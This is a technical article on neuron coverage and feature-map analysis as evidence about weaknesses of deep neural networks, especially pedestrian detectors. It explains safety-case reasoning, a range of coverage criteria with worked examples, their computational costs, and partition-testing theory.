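# Neuron coverage and feature-map analysis as evidence about the weaknesses of deep neural networks

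## Why test results do not speak for untested inputs

Neuron coverage and feature-map analysis both examine the inside of a deep neural network, the kind of program behind most modern image recognition, to judge how it will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. Neuron coverage measures what share of the network's neurons a set of tests activates. Feature-map analysis examines which parts of an image the network's layers respond to. Engineers took an interest in both because the usual way of judging a network, running it on a collection of examples and counting the mistakes, gives little information about other examples. This gap matters most where a mistake can kill someone, and a good deal of the safety research concerns finding pedestrians in images from a car's camera.

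### Inside a pedestrian detector

A pedestrian detector takes in an image and returns a list of boxes, each of which should enclose a person. The image enters as a grid of numbers giving the brightness and colour of every pixel. These numbers pass through a series of layers, and each layer consists of many small computing units called neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies a simple function f to the sum:

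a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation for that image. A common choice of f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron with zero activation does not affect the neurons after it.

Most image networks contain convolutional layers, where a small grid of weights called a filter, perhaps 3 by 3, moves across the image and produces one activation at each position. These activations form a grid called a feature map. A filter that responds to vertical edges produces high values along lamp posts and trouser legs and low values over bare tarmac. One layer may have hundreds of filters, and the next layer takes their maps as input, so later filters can respond to combinations of edges and colours, and eventually to something like a wheel or a face.

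Developers set the network's weights by training it on images in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. They run the network on these images, compute a loss that grows with the disagreement between its boxes and the drawn ones, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many rounds, they freeze the weights and test the network on images they held back. These are often a random part of the same dataset, as Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) note in *DeepXplore*. The test score consists of the rates of false negatives (pedestrians without a box) and false positives (boxes without a pedestrian).

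### What a high score leaves unexamined

Suppose a detector finds all 10,000 pedestrians in its test suite. If those pedestrians are independent random draws from exactly the traffic the car will meet, a standard calculation puts the true miss rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. That is not very reassuring for a fleet that passes millions of people a day, and test data almost never meet this sampling condition. A driving system's operating domain includes all the roads, regions, weather and times of day for which its makers intend it. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, list several ways a test dataset can depart from that domain: bias, imbalance, and too few of the critical scenarios in which poor performance would defeat a safety goal.

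Part of the trouble is that no complete specification exists. One can write down the right output of a list-sorting program for any input, but no one can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) observes that this is what makes machine learning attractive, since the network infers the function from examples. But it leaves the tester with no list of cases to work through, and no rule for whether a child in a dinosaur costume or a life-size figure on a poster counts as a pedestrian. The boxes drawn on the dataset's images stand in for the missing specification, but they settle such questions only for those images. Safety engineers speak of a semantic gap, which *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes as the distance between what people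 intend a system to do and what they have managed to specify.

Rare situations are a further problem, because the dangerous ones seldom appear in recorded data. In the standard night-time track test run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers, and the Honda CR-V earned an "advanced" rating. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports later trials in which the same model did not slow at all for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs, under any of three levels of street lighting. It shed 95% of its speed for a dummy in white under modest lighting, and a Subaru Forester stopped in all but one trial. These trials tested whole braking systems, including sensors, and the cause of the Honda's behaviour is unknown, so they do not show a flaw in a neural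 network as such. They do show that a system can earn a good rating and still fail completely in a condition that the rating test did not include. The problem can also persist while average performance improves. AAA's *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025) found that such systems now avoid 60% of night-time collisions, up from none in 2019, but that high-visibility clothing can still interfere with detection.

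A score can leave out even cases that are in the data. Researchers usually compare pedestrian detectors on a "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, a public collection of street images. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) points out that this subset can exclude a person standing directly in front of the car. Averages also mask differences between groups of cases. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared eight detectors and found that miss rates rose consistently when something hid part of the body.

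A neural network's correct results on test inputs do not guarantee correct results on the inputs between them, whereas a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its sum on, and each pattern of zeros across the network amounts to a different linear formula from pixels to output. A large network has an enormous number of these patterns, and a small change to the image can switch the network from one to another, or change the answer without changing the pattern. Pei and colleagues found an example in a network that steers a car from camera images. It correctly steered left for one picture of a bend, but steered right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version of the same picture.

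Finally, the inputs change. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) gives everyday examples of distribution shift, including new car models, different clothing, a camera mounted at another angle, and a network trained on European streets but used in Asia. The effect can be large. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), detectors trained only on BDD100K, a public set of driving images, reached just 64.1% mean average precision on another set, KITTI, although both show ordinary road traffic. This measure penalises both missed people and false boxes, and a perfect score is 100%.

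### Weaknesses and wrong outputs

A single missed pedestrian may mean very little. The frame may have been blurred, or the person may have been forty pixels high and half in shadow. A safety engineer wants to know whether the miss has a systematic cause. Sämann and colleagues call such a cause an insufficiency, which is a latent weakness of the network that produces a wrong output when a particular input triggers it. They distinguish it from an error, which is the wrong output itself, and from a failure, which is a malfunction of the whole vehicle, such as braking for no reason. A network can have an insufficiency for years without producing an error, and an error need not lead to a failure if, say, the next frame corrects it.

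A detector that relies on legs to recognize people will do well on any test suite in which most people's legs are visible, but it will tend to miss people behind parked cars. A low overall miss rate doesn't reveal this pattern. In 2019, Burton and colleagues looked for this kind of dependence in an experiment on feature maps.

Sämann and colleagues sort the insufficiencies of deep neural networks into five categories. The two most relevant here are lack of generalisation, where accuracy drops because the data differ from the training data, and lack of robustness, where dirt on the lens, sensor noise or an adversarial alteration causes errors. The others are lack of explainability, implausible outputs (such as a pedestrian of impossible size) and inefficiency.

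The distinction has a counterpart in car safety standards. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards that arise because a function cannot perceive its surroundings well enough, even when the system has none of the faults covered by older standards, such as a broken chip or a programming error. The standard calls the circumstances that expose this weakness "triggering conditions". Its "functional insufficiencies" are broader than the insufficiencies of a trained network because they include gaps in the specification.

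### The step from sample to domain

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Its top-level claim might be that a detector misses few enough people on city streets. Narrower claims support that claim, and test reports and analyses support the narrower ones. Some safety cases add a confidence argument, which gives reasons to believe that a piece of evidence supports its claim.

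Burton and colleagues set out what such a confidence argument has to establish for a trained network. Let I be the set of all inputs in the domain, M(i) the network's output for input i, and S(i) the correct output. Ideally, M(i) = S(i) for every i in I. Since nobody can write down S in full, they use a contract instead, with assumptions A about the inputs (street furniture or prams may hide part of a person) and guarantees G about the outputs (the box lies within a set number of pixels of the person, and the share of missed people stays under a set limit). A network fulfils the contract if G(i, M(i)) holds for every input i that satisfies A(i).

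No real detector manages this without exception, so the requirement becomes a probability, ρ, that the guarantees hold. It must exceed a level that they call ContractPerformance. Developers cannot observe ρ over the whole domain. What they have is some measurement E on a sample s, and they need this inference:

E(s) > MeasurementTarget ⇒ ρ(G(i, M(i))) > ContractPerformance

Here s is a subset of I, and both s and i satisfy the assumptions. The formula means that if the measurement on the sample exceeds its target, the probability of correct behaviour over the whole domain exceeds the required level. E could be the share of tests passed or the share of neurons that the tests activated. Developers can also combine several measurements on the left-hand side, each with its own sample and target. In every version, the arrow stands for an empirical claim about a particular network and domain, and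 computing E(s) carefully cannot establish that claim.

The notation is a little loose, because for a fixed network and a fixed image the guarantees either hold or they don't. The probability has to come from the way images arise in use. The 2023 paper on assurance uncertainty makes this more precise by weighting every input by how often it occurs in the operating domain. These weights can greatly change the failure rate. If a detector misses 1% of people by day and 20% by night, it misses about 2% on a test suite with 5% night images, but 8.6% in a fleet that does 40% of its driving at night. Nobody knows the weights exactly for a domain as complex as city traffic, so the paper treats any measured failure rate as an approximation, separated from the real one by an "assurance gap" that further argument has to close.

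Burton and colleagues break the inference into four claims, two about the sample and two about the measurement. Put as questions, they apply to a test score, a coverage figure or a study of feature maps alike:

- Can it find faults? The sample has to be capable of exposing the faults that would break the guarantees. A suite in which everyone's legs are visible cannot expose a detector that depends on legs.
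- Is the measurement relevant to performance? There should be a demonstrable correlation between reaching the target and reaching the required performance. For a miss rate the connection is fairly direct. For a count of active neurons somebody has to show that there is one.
- Is the sample representative? The value measured on the sample should be close to the value one would get on the whole domain.
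- Does the result extrapolate? It should indicate performance across the whole domain even where the cause of a weakness is one that nobody has thought of.

The first and third questions call for different test data. Sahu and Carlan define a good test dataset as one full of problematic inputs, and they expect measured performance to fall when testers add such inputs. Adding them is a sensible way to find faults, but the resulting score no longer estimates how often the system fails on the road. A random sample of ordinary traffic can provide that estimate but is less useful for finding faults.

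### The idea borrowed from software testing

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before neural networks, and one of their answers was code coverage. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test executes. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes at decision points that the tests exercise. Suppose a program reads a distance, brakes if the distance is under ten metres, and then logs the reading. A test at five metres executes every statement but only one of the two branches. A second test at twenty metres covers the other branch.

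Low coverage is definite evidence of a gap in testing, because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line it never runs. Pei and colleagues illustrate this with a program that misbehaves only when its input is one particular 32-bit number. Each random test has about a one in four billion chance of using that number, but a coverage report would show that part of the code had never run. High coverage is weaker evidence, because a line that divides by a variable may run a thousand times without trouble before the variable is zero and the fault appears. Still, *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) gives the usual reasoning that covering more statements improves the chance of finding a problem.

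Code coverage is useless for testing a neural network, because nearly any image runs all of the code, a short routine that multiplies and adds. What the network has learned is in the weights. Pei and colleagues ran ten random inputs through each of fifteen networks and found 100% code coverage every time. They then counted the neurons whose activation exceeded 0.75 for at least one of the ten inputs, after scaling activations to between 0 and 1 where layers had different ranges. The share was never above 34%, and it was between 0.3% and 1.5% for three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On this view, most of the network's logic had gone untested, and coverage could be measured in neurons instead of statements of code. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the network variant of statement coverage.

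The case for neuron coverage rested on the idea that each neuron picks out its own feature, so that activating more neurons exercises more of the learned rules. Pei and colleagues offered some support from a small network that reads handwritten digits. Two images of the same digit shared on average 74 of their roughly 84 active neurons, and images of different digits shared 46. So activations do depend on the content of the image, at least between classes, but the overlap figures don't show whether they also differ between right and wrong answers. Neuron coverage also differs from statement coverage in software. A programmer writes each statement for a purpose, and a fault can often be traced to a particular place in the code, whereas a network's mistake may arise from many neurons that each look unremarkable. And a statement either runs or does not, but an activation is a number, so somebody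 has to choose how large it must be before the neuron counts as covered.

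## How the coverage criteria are computed

Every coverage criterion needs a list of things to cover and a rule for when a test suite has covered one of them. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, write this as a single formula. With U for the list of units and D for the test suite,

coverage(D) = [sum of φ(u, D) over all units u in U] / |U|

In most criteria, φ(u, D) is 1 if at least one test in D meets the condition for unit u, and 0 otherwise, so the result is the share of units covered. For neuron coverage, the units are single neurons and the condition is an activation above a threshold. Many later criteria use other units, such as sections of a neuron's range, pairs of neurons or whole layers, often because their inventors thought neuron coverage too easy to satisfy. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed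 89 papers in which researchers use coverage to decide whether testing has gone far enough, to steer the generation of new tests, or to pick unlabelled inputs worth labelling by hand.

### Single neurons

Take a layer of four neurons, A to D, and three tests with these activations:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Test 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Test 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

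With a threshold of 0.5, test 1 covers neurons A and C, so neuron coverage is 2/4. Test 2 activates the same two neurons and leaves the score unchanged. Test 3 covers B, which raises the score to 3/4. D stays at zero throughout. It may respond to something missing from these images, or no realistic image may activate it, and the score is the same in both cases.

This calculation does not use the correct labels. If test 3 shows a child, coverage is 3/4 whether the detector found the child or missed it. A tester can therefore compute coverage for thousands of unlabelled images. But a confidence argument requires evidence that coverage is linked to performance, which the formula cannot provide.

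Neuron coverage takes no account of anything a neuron does after its first high activation. DeepGauge, a set of criteria that Ma and colleagues published in 2018, makes use of more of the neuron's range. The tester first runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest activation, "low" and "high". Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, put the main DeepGauge criteria into a common notation, which comes to this:

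- k-multisection coverage = sections that some test hits / (k × neurons), where the range from low to high has k equal sections. The aim is to check that the tests exercise the whole of each neuron's ordinary range.
- Boundary coverage = (neurons that some test pushes above high + neurons that some test pushes below low) / (2 × neurons). This looks for corner cases, meaning activations that the training data never produced.
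- Strong-activation coverage = neurons that some test pushes above high / neurons.
- Top-k coverage = neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on some test / neurons. Here the aim is to see which neurons dominate a layer.

Suppose the training range is 0 to 1 for all four neurons, and each range is split into k = 2 sections. Test 1 hits the upper sections of A and C and the lower sections of B and D, so multisection coverage is 4/8. Test 2 hits the same four. Test 3 adds the lower sections of A and C and the upper section of B, raising coverage to 7/8. Only the upper section of D is missed. Neuron coverage has the same gap, but its score is 75% rather than 87.5%. For top-k coverage with k = 1, the most active neuron is A in test 1, C in test 2 and B in test 3. The score is again 3/4, but here test 2 contributes to it.

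Boundary coverage is zero here because no activation left the training range. If the training data had activated each neuron only up to 0.85, the two activations of 0.9 would lie outside that range, and strong-activation coverage would be 2/4. Boundary coverage would be 2/8, and it could never exceed one half, because a ReLU neuron cannot go below a training minimum of zero. For LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, Usman and colleagues measured a boundary coverage of 0.58%, exactly half the strong-activation coverage of 1.16%, which suggests that no test fell below a training minimum.

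### Pairs, combinations and paths

Pei and colleagues illustrate the need for coverage with an imaginary network that sorts images into faces and cars. One of its neurons detects noses and another detects red. The network might classify a picture of a clown as a car, and ordinary testing would never reveal this because so few images activate both neurons. Neuron coverage would not reveal it either, because it counts each neuron separately. A test suite containing any face and a red car covers both neurons without including a clown.

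Combinatorial coverage deals with this by counting the on/off states of every group of t neurons in a layer. The four-neuron layer has six pairs with four possible states each, for a total of 24 conditions. At a threshold of 0.5, tests 1 and 2 meet the same six conditions and test 3 meets six others, so pairwise coverage is only 12/24.

In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) consider pairs that span two adjacent layers. They follow modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which NASA developed and which guidance for avionics software applies to the most critical programs. A decision in a program often combines several true-or-false conditions, such as "(P or Q) and R". Under MC/DC, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. When Q is false and R is true, switching P from true to false changes the decision from true to false,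 so two tests are enough to show this for P. Two more are enough for Q and R.

In sign-sign coverage, a neuron in one layer takes the place of the condition and a neuron in the next layer takes the place of the decision. A neuron's sign is positive if the ReLU passes its sum on unchanged, and negative if the ReLU replaces the sum with zero. Two tests cover the pair (i, j) if:

- neuron i changes sign between the two tests;
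- no other neuron in the same layer changes sign;
- neuron j, in the next layer, changes sign.

The score is the share of all such neuron pairs that at least one pair of tests covers. Sun and colleagues add three related criteria for cases where an activation changes in size but not in sign. In value-sign coverage, no neuron in the first layer changes sign, but the layer's activations change a lot in size and j changes sign. In sign-value coverage, only i changes sign, and j changes a lot in size. Value-value coverage uses only changes in size. The tester has to choose how large a change must be to count. Sun and colleagues set the threshold at a factor of 2 for sign-value coverage and 5 for value-value coverage, and acknowledge that these choices were experimental.

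They regard a covered pair as evidence that the first neuron independently affects the second. The conditions for coverage don't guarantee this, as their worked example shows. Three neurons feed the decision neuron, with weights 2, −7 and 1. One input produces activations of 0.4, 0 and 0, which give the decision neuron a sum of 0.8. Another produces 0, 2 and 0, which give it a sum of −14. Only the first of the three neurons changes sign (a sum of exactly zero counts as positive), so the two inputs cover its pair with the decision neuron. Yet the −14 comes entirely from the second neuron, which rose from 0 to 2. If only the first neuron had changed, the sum would have been 0, and the decision neuron would have kept its sign.

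Safety coverage is stricter still. It counts the patterns of signs that inputs can produce across the whole network, and full coverage requires at least one test for each. The four-neuron layer has at most 16 patterns. A, B and C are above zero in all three tests, so if we take D's sum to be negative each time, the tests all produce the same pattern. No sign in the layer then changes between tests, so they also cannot cover any sign-sign pair that starts there.

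Path criteria follow activity through several layers. The simplest version lists every chain of neurons through a given number of consecutive layers, with each neuron on or off. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) keeps only the neurons that contribute most to a decision. It starts from the network's score for the predicted class and works backwards with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides this score among the neurons of each layer so that the shares add up to the score. In each layer, it keeps the neurons with the largest positive shares until their total exceeds a fraction α of the score. These neurons form the input's critical decision path.

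They do this for all the training data, group the paths of each class into clusters, and merge every cluster into one typical path, which consists of the neurons that occur in more than a fraction β of its members. For a new test they compare its path with each typical path of the predicted class, layer by layer:

J = neurons in both paths / neurons in either path

Structure-based path coverage divides the range of J into m equal intervals and records which interval each test falls into. Its value is the number of intervals that the test suite hits, divided by classes × clusters × layers × m. Activation-based path coverage replaces J with the distance between the test's activations along the typical path and those of the most similar training input.

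To choose α, β and the number of clusters, Xie and colleagues set neurons to zero and checked whether the predictions changed. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the paths for α = 0.8 contained an average of 13.3% of each layer's neurons. Setting those neurons to zero changed every prediction, while setting all the others to zero changed 1.5% of predictions. This ties the neurons on the paths to the network's decisions much more closely than a simple activation threshold does, whether those decisions are right or wrong.

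Causal coverage is the share of connections between neurons that a test suite recovers. Ren and colleagues describe how to test a connection from neuron x to neuron y. The other neurons that feed y may vary along with x and distort the comparison, so the procedure multiplies the activation of each such neuron v by 1 − α, where α here is the absolute covariance of v with x as a share of the total for all these other neurons. It then recomputes y and tests statistically whether x and the new y are independent across the test suite. If they are not, the suite has recovered the connection. The reweighting partly removes the kind of interference seen in Sun and colleagues' example, where a second neuron caused the change.

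### Distance and spread

Surprise coverage compares each test with the training data. The tester records the activations of a chosen layer for every training input and then measures how far a test's activations lie from them. There are three common measures:

- Likelihood surprise is −log p(a), where a is the test's list of activations and p is a density that the tester estimates from the training activations.
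- Distance surprise is a ratio. The numerator is the distance from a to the nearest training input of the predicted class, and the denominator is the distance from that training input to the nearest one of any other class.
- Mahalanobis surprise is √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the training activations for a class. It is a distance that allows for how widely, and in which directions, those activations normally vary.

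To turn surprise into coverage, the tester sets an upper bound, divides the range below it into equal buckets, and computes the share of buckets that contain at least one test. As a simplified example, suppose the training data consist of one input with activations (0.8, 0.1, 0.7, 0), and surprise is the distance from it. Tests 1 and 2 are 0.14 and 0.17 away, and test 3 is 1.17 away. With ten buckets up to a bound of 2, tests 1 and 2 share the first bucket and test 3 is in the sixth, so coverage is 2/10. With a bound of 1, test 3 is out of range and coverage drops to 1/10, even though test 3 is the most surprising. Only distance counts, so two tests that are equally far from the training data fall in the same bucket even if they differ from it in completely different ways.

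Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, object to cutting activations or distances into discrete states at all. Neurons in a layer tend to rise and fall together, they argue, so the layer is the proper unit. Their criterion, NLC (short for neural coverage), uses the covariance of every two neurons i and j over the tests:

cov(i, j) = average of (aᵢ − mean of aᵢ) × (aⱼ − mean of aⱼ)

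When i and j are the same neuron, the covariance is that neuron's variance. For a layer with m neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all m × m covariances and divides by m². The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. In the four-neuron example, NLC is 0 after test 1 because a single test has no spread. It rises to about 0.004 after test 2, which added nothing to neuron coverage, and to about 0.053 after test 3.

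A test close to the average can reduce a variance, so Yuan and colleagues update the NLC value only when it increases. Ren and colleagues point out that an incremental version of NLC, which admits a test only if it enlarges the covariance matrix, depends on the order of the tests. NLC has no maximum, so a value of 0.053 means little without another test suite's value on the same network for comparison. Yuan and colleagues concede that coverage values are hard to interpret. Whether more spread makes a better test suite is an experimental question, and NLC has met objections on that question too.

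### Choices that change the score

Changing only the threshold can turn a nearly perfect score into a poor one. When Usman and colleagues ran the standard CIFAR-10 test images through ResNet20, a convolutional network, neuron coverage was 100% at thresholds of 0 and 0.2, 99.16% at 0.5 and 13.99% at 0.75. The number of sections also affects coverage. On LeNet-1, another digit-recognition network, multisection coverage fell from 95% with 10 sections to 60% with 1,000.

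Their reported top-k coverage on LeNet-1 falls from 88.57% for k = 10 to 1.0% for k = 1,000. Under the definition, coverage cannot fall as k grows, because any neuron in the top ten is also in the top thousand. Either the tool computed something else or the figures are wrong. A safety engineer given a coverage figure would do well to ask for the code that produced it.

Coverage also depends on how activations are scaled. If the tester rescales each layer for every input so that its lowest activation becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, each test covers at least one neuron per layer at any threshold below 1, however weakly the layer responded. In the example, the raw activations give a coverage of 2/4 at a threshold of 0.85, from A and B. After rescaling, C reaches 1 in test 2, and coverage rises to 3/4. Without rescaling, coverage can change even when the network's outputs do not. In a ReLU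 network, multiplying all the weights and constants leading into a layer by ten and dividing the weights leading out of it by ten leaves the outputs for every image exactly the same. The layer's activations become ten times larger, so neuron coverage at a fixed positive threshold may rise, and the layer's NLC grows a hundredfold.

In a convolutional layer, a neuron can mean either one position in a feature map or a whole filter. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation of Hidden Features* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) uses a small digit-recognition network whose first layer has 8 filters, each with a 26 by 26 feature map. That layer has 5,408 neurons if each position counts as one, or 8 if each filter does. Published counts often seem to use filters. Yuan and colleagues list 12,426 neurons for the network VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and 13,416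 on ImageNet. Although ImageNet images are far larger, the difference of 990 is just the number of extra classes.

Counting filters requires a rule for reducing each feature map to one number, usually the mean or the maximum. If a 4 by 4 map has a single activation of 0.9 and zeros elsewhere, its maximum is 0.9 and its mean is about 0.06, so at a threshold of 0.5 the filter counts as covered only under the maximum. In pedestrian detection, the choice of rule affects the small, distant figures that take up only a few positions in the map. Usman and colleagues also use feature maps as the units for sign-sign coverage and related criteria, to keep the number of pairs manageable.

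How much each layer affects the overall score depends on how neurons are counted. In Berthier and colleagues' network, counting every position gives the first layer more than a hundred times as many neurons as the later layer, which has 42, so the later layer hardly affects the score. The later layer dominates if the tester counts filters instead. For surprise coverage, the tester often picks a single layer. Xie and colleagues chose the last layer of VGG16 because it gave the best result.

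### What the criteria cost

All the criteria require running every test through the network once, but the additional computing resources they need differ enormously. The table draws mainly on the analysis by Ren and colleagues.

| Criterion | Additional computation grows with | Main items to store |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | tests × neurons | one yes/no entry per neuron |
| k-multisection coverage | tests × k × neurons, plus a pass over the training data | k + 2 entries per neuron |
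| Boundary and strong-activation coverage | tests × neurons, plus a pass over the training data | 3 entries per neuron |
| Top-k coverage | sorting each layer for each test | one yes/no entry per neuron |
| NLC | tests × the squared width of each layer | one covariance per pair of neurons in a layer |
| Likelihood and distance surprise | tests × training inputs × neurons | the activations of all training inputs |
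| Sign-sign coverage | pairs of tests × neurons squared | one entry per connection |
| Combinatorial coverage | tests × groups of t neurons | 2ᵗ states per group |
| Coverage of all paths through k layers | tests × the product of the layers' widths | 2ᵏ states per path |

Ren and colleagues class the last two as exponential. More exactly, the number of conditions grows rapidly as the groups get larger or the paths get longer. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 2 million conditions for pairs and 1.3 billion for triples. With 100 neurons per layer, there are 8 million conditions for paths through three layers and 320 billion for paths through five. Safety coverage grows exponentially with the number of neurons, since m ReLU neurons can have up to 2ᵐ patterns of signs, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 neurons.

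Some criteria are too slow to be practical even though their running time isn't exponential. Sign-sign coverage compares pairs of tests, and a suite of 10,000 tests contains about 50 million pairs. Yuan and colleagues found this criterion infeasible on modern networks. They needed more than 12 hours to compute distance surprise for a single ImageNet test suite, compared with a few minutes for the faster criteria. Running time also depends heavily on the implementation. When Yuan and colleagues rewrote the published code for the older criteria as matrix operations, it ran over 100 times faster.

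### Learned features as units

Another response to the weaknesses of neuron coverage is to stop using neurons as units. Berthier and colleagues argue that a single neuron has no clear meaning and that testers should count the features a layer has learned. To find these features, they run the training data through the network and apply principal component analysis or a related method to each chosen layer. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of activations that vary most, and two or three of these sums then represent hundreds of neurons. The researchers divide each feature's range into intervals and add an open-ended interval on each side for values outside the training range.

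The features become the nodes of a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node carries a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes before it. Here every feature depends on all the features of the previous chosen layer. The tester keeps this structure and fills in the tables from the test suite. An interval counts as covered if at least a fraction ε of the tests fall into it. The basic score, which Berthier and colleagues abbreviate as BFCov, is

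BFCov = average over all features of (intervals covered / intervals of that feature)

BFCov is the counterpart of multisection coverage. A second score, BFdCov, is more like MC/DC. For each feature after the first layer, it measures the share of combinations whose conditional probability is at least ε, where a combination is one interval of that feature together with one interval of every feature in the previous layer. Combinations that involve an uncovered interval of the feature itself count as satisfied, so that a gap that lowers BFCov does not also lower BFdCov. In Berthier and colleagues' example, the tests reach every interval, so BFCov is 1. Two of the four features after the first layer are each missing one combination out of eight, so BFdCov is the average (1 + 1 + 7/8 + 7/8)/4, or about 94%. The overall score is the product of the two.

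Because of the fraction ε, adding tests can lower BFCov, whereas it can never lower neuron coverage. With ε at 1%, one test out of 100 is enough to cover an interval. If a tester adds 100 more tests that fall elsewhere, the share drops to 0.5% and the interval is no longer covered. BFCov therefore partly measures how evenly the tests are spread across intervals, and adding many similar images can lower it.

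The number of features per layer also has to stay small. With five intervals per feature, a feature's table has 625 entries if each layer has three features, and almost 49 million if each has ten. But principal component analysis selects the features that vary most in the training data. When few are kept, a feature that matters only in rare cases, such as a person in a wheelchair, may contribute too little variation to become a unit.

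Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, in *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the plain average with a weighted one, on the grounds that some features influence the output more than others. To find the weight of a feature f, they disturb its values in the data, recompute the Bayesian network's probabilities, and measure the distance δ between the old and new probabilities:

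weight of f = δ for f / sum of δ over all features

Weighted coverage is then the sum, over all features, of each feature's weight times the fraction of its intervals that are covered. *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction* (Alshareef, 2023) gives the weights some further support. It uses the Bayesian network itself to predict image labels, and disturbing different features reduces the network's accuracy by different amounts.

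The weighting can make very little difference. In a worked example of the second score, three features are each missing one of 27 combinations and a fourth is missing two. The weighted score is 95.1%, compared with 95.4% if the weights were equal, because the feature missing two combinations is heavily weighted.

Weighted and unweighted coverage scores are on different scales, so the same test suite can score higher under one than under the other. Alshareef and colleagues report higher coverage with their weighted metrics and present this as an advantage, but the higher score doesn't by itself show one. A count of newly covered intervals is easier to compare. In one setting they describe in detail, 100 rounds of test generation reached two new intervals under the unweighted score and three under the weighted one.

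## What theory says about covered and uncovered inputs

Suppose a tester has activated every neuron of a pedestrian detector and seen a right answer on every test. To conclude anything about other images, the tester must assume that the detector is either right on all inputs that meet the same internal condition or wrong on all of them. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a group of inputs homogeneous if a program succeeds on all of them or fails on all of them. When a coverage criterion groups inputs by internal condition, a passed test shows that the network is right on the rest of the group only if the group is homogeneous.

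### Inputs that are right or wrong together

A network with a single ReLU neuron shows how the premise fails. The input is a number x between −4 and 4. The neuron's activation equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the network answers "yes" whenever the activation is above 0. The correct answer is "yes" only for x from 0 to 2.

The tester tries −1 and 1. The network correctly outputs "no" for −1 and "yes" for 1, and the two tests exercise both states of the neuron, so neuron coverage is 100%. Safety coverage, which requires a test for every pattern of signs, is also 100%, because one neuron has only two patterns. Yet the network wrongly outputs "yes" for every x between 2 and 4, which is a quarter of the input range.

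Hamlet and Taylor's analysis shows where the reasoning goes astray. They sort the inputs twice, once by the program's output and once by the correct output, and combine the two:

| | Correct answer "no" | Correct answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Network answers "no" | −4 to 0 | none |
| Network answers "yes" | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |

Each group in this table is homogeneous by construction. Hamlet and Taylor prove that a test suite with one input from every non-empty group passes if and only if the program is correct. They also call the partition "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing". To pick a test between 2 and 4, the tester has to know that this group exists, and showing that no such group exists is already a proof of correctness.

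Coverage criteria use only the rows of the table. They group inputs by what happens inside the network, which may not show where the correct answer changes. A finer criterion can still help. Multisection coverage with two sections, for activations from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4, would require a test above 2, and any such test exposes the fault. But that depends on the fault being wide. If the network were wrong only between 3.50 and 3.51 and the range were split into ten sections, a random test in the section containing the fault would expose it one time in 40. It also depends on the training data. If the data stopped at 2, the sections would stop there too, and only boundary coverage would require a test above 2.

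Overlapping conditions, such as the activation of different neurons, create a further difficulty. Suppose the inputs that activate neuron A are homogeneous, meaning the network is right on all of them or wrong on all of them, and the same holds for neuron B. If one image activates both neurons, the network must be right on both groups or wrong on both. Hamlet and Taylor make this point about statement coverage, where every input executes the program's first statement. Almost any picture activates many neurons in an image network, so overlaps link most of the groups. Taken literally, the homogeneity premise would then mean that the network is right on nearly everything or wrong on nearly everything.

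Nobody believes that classes of inputs are homogeneous for a real detector, but a defender of coverage can reasonably believe that inputs with similar internal activity tend to succeed or fail together. That may well be true, but it has to be tested by experiment, and a tendency does not support the same conclusions as homogeneity. Testers can still use theory to work out how much they should expect to gain from classes that are only roughly homogeneous.

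### Partition testing against random testing

Software engineers have studied this question for decades as partition testing, in which the tester divides the inputs into classes and tries at least one from each. Coverage testing is partition testing with overlapping classes. Random testing ignores the classes and draws its tests from the whole domain. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the debate over the two methods to two textbooks of the late 1970s. One called random testing probably the poorest method of all, and the other recommended it for the final testing of a program.

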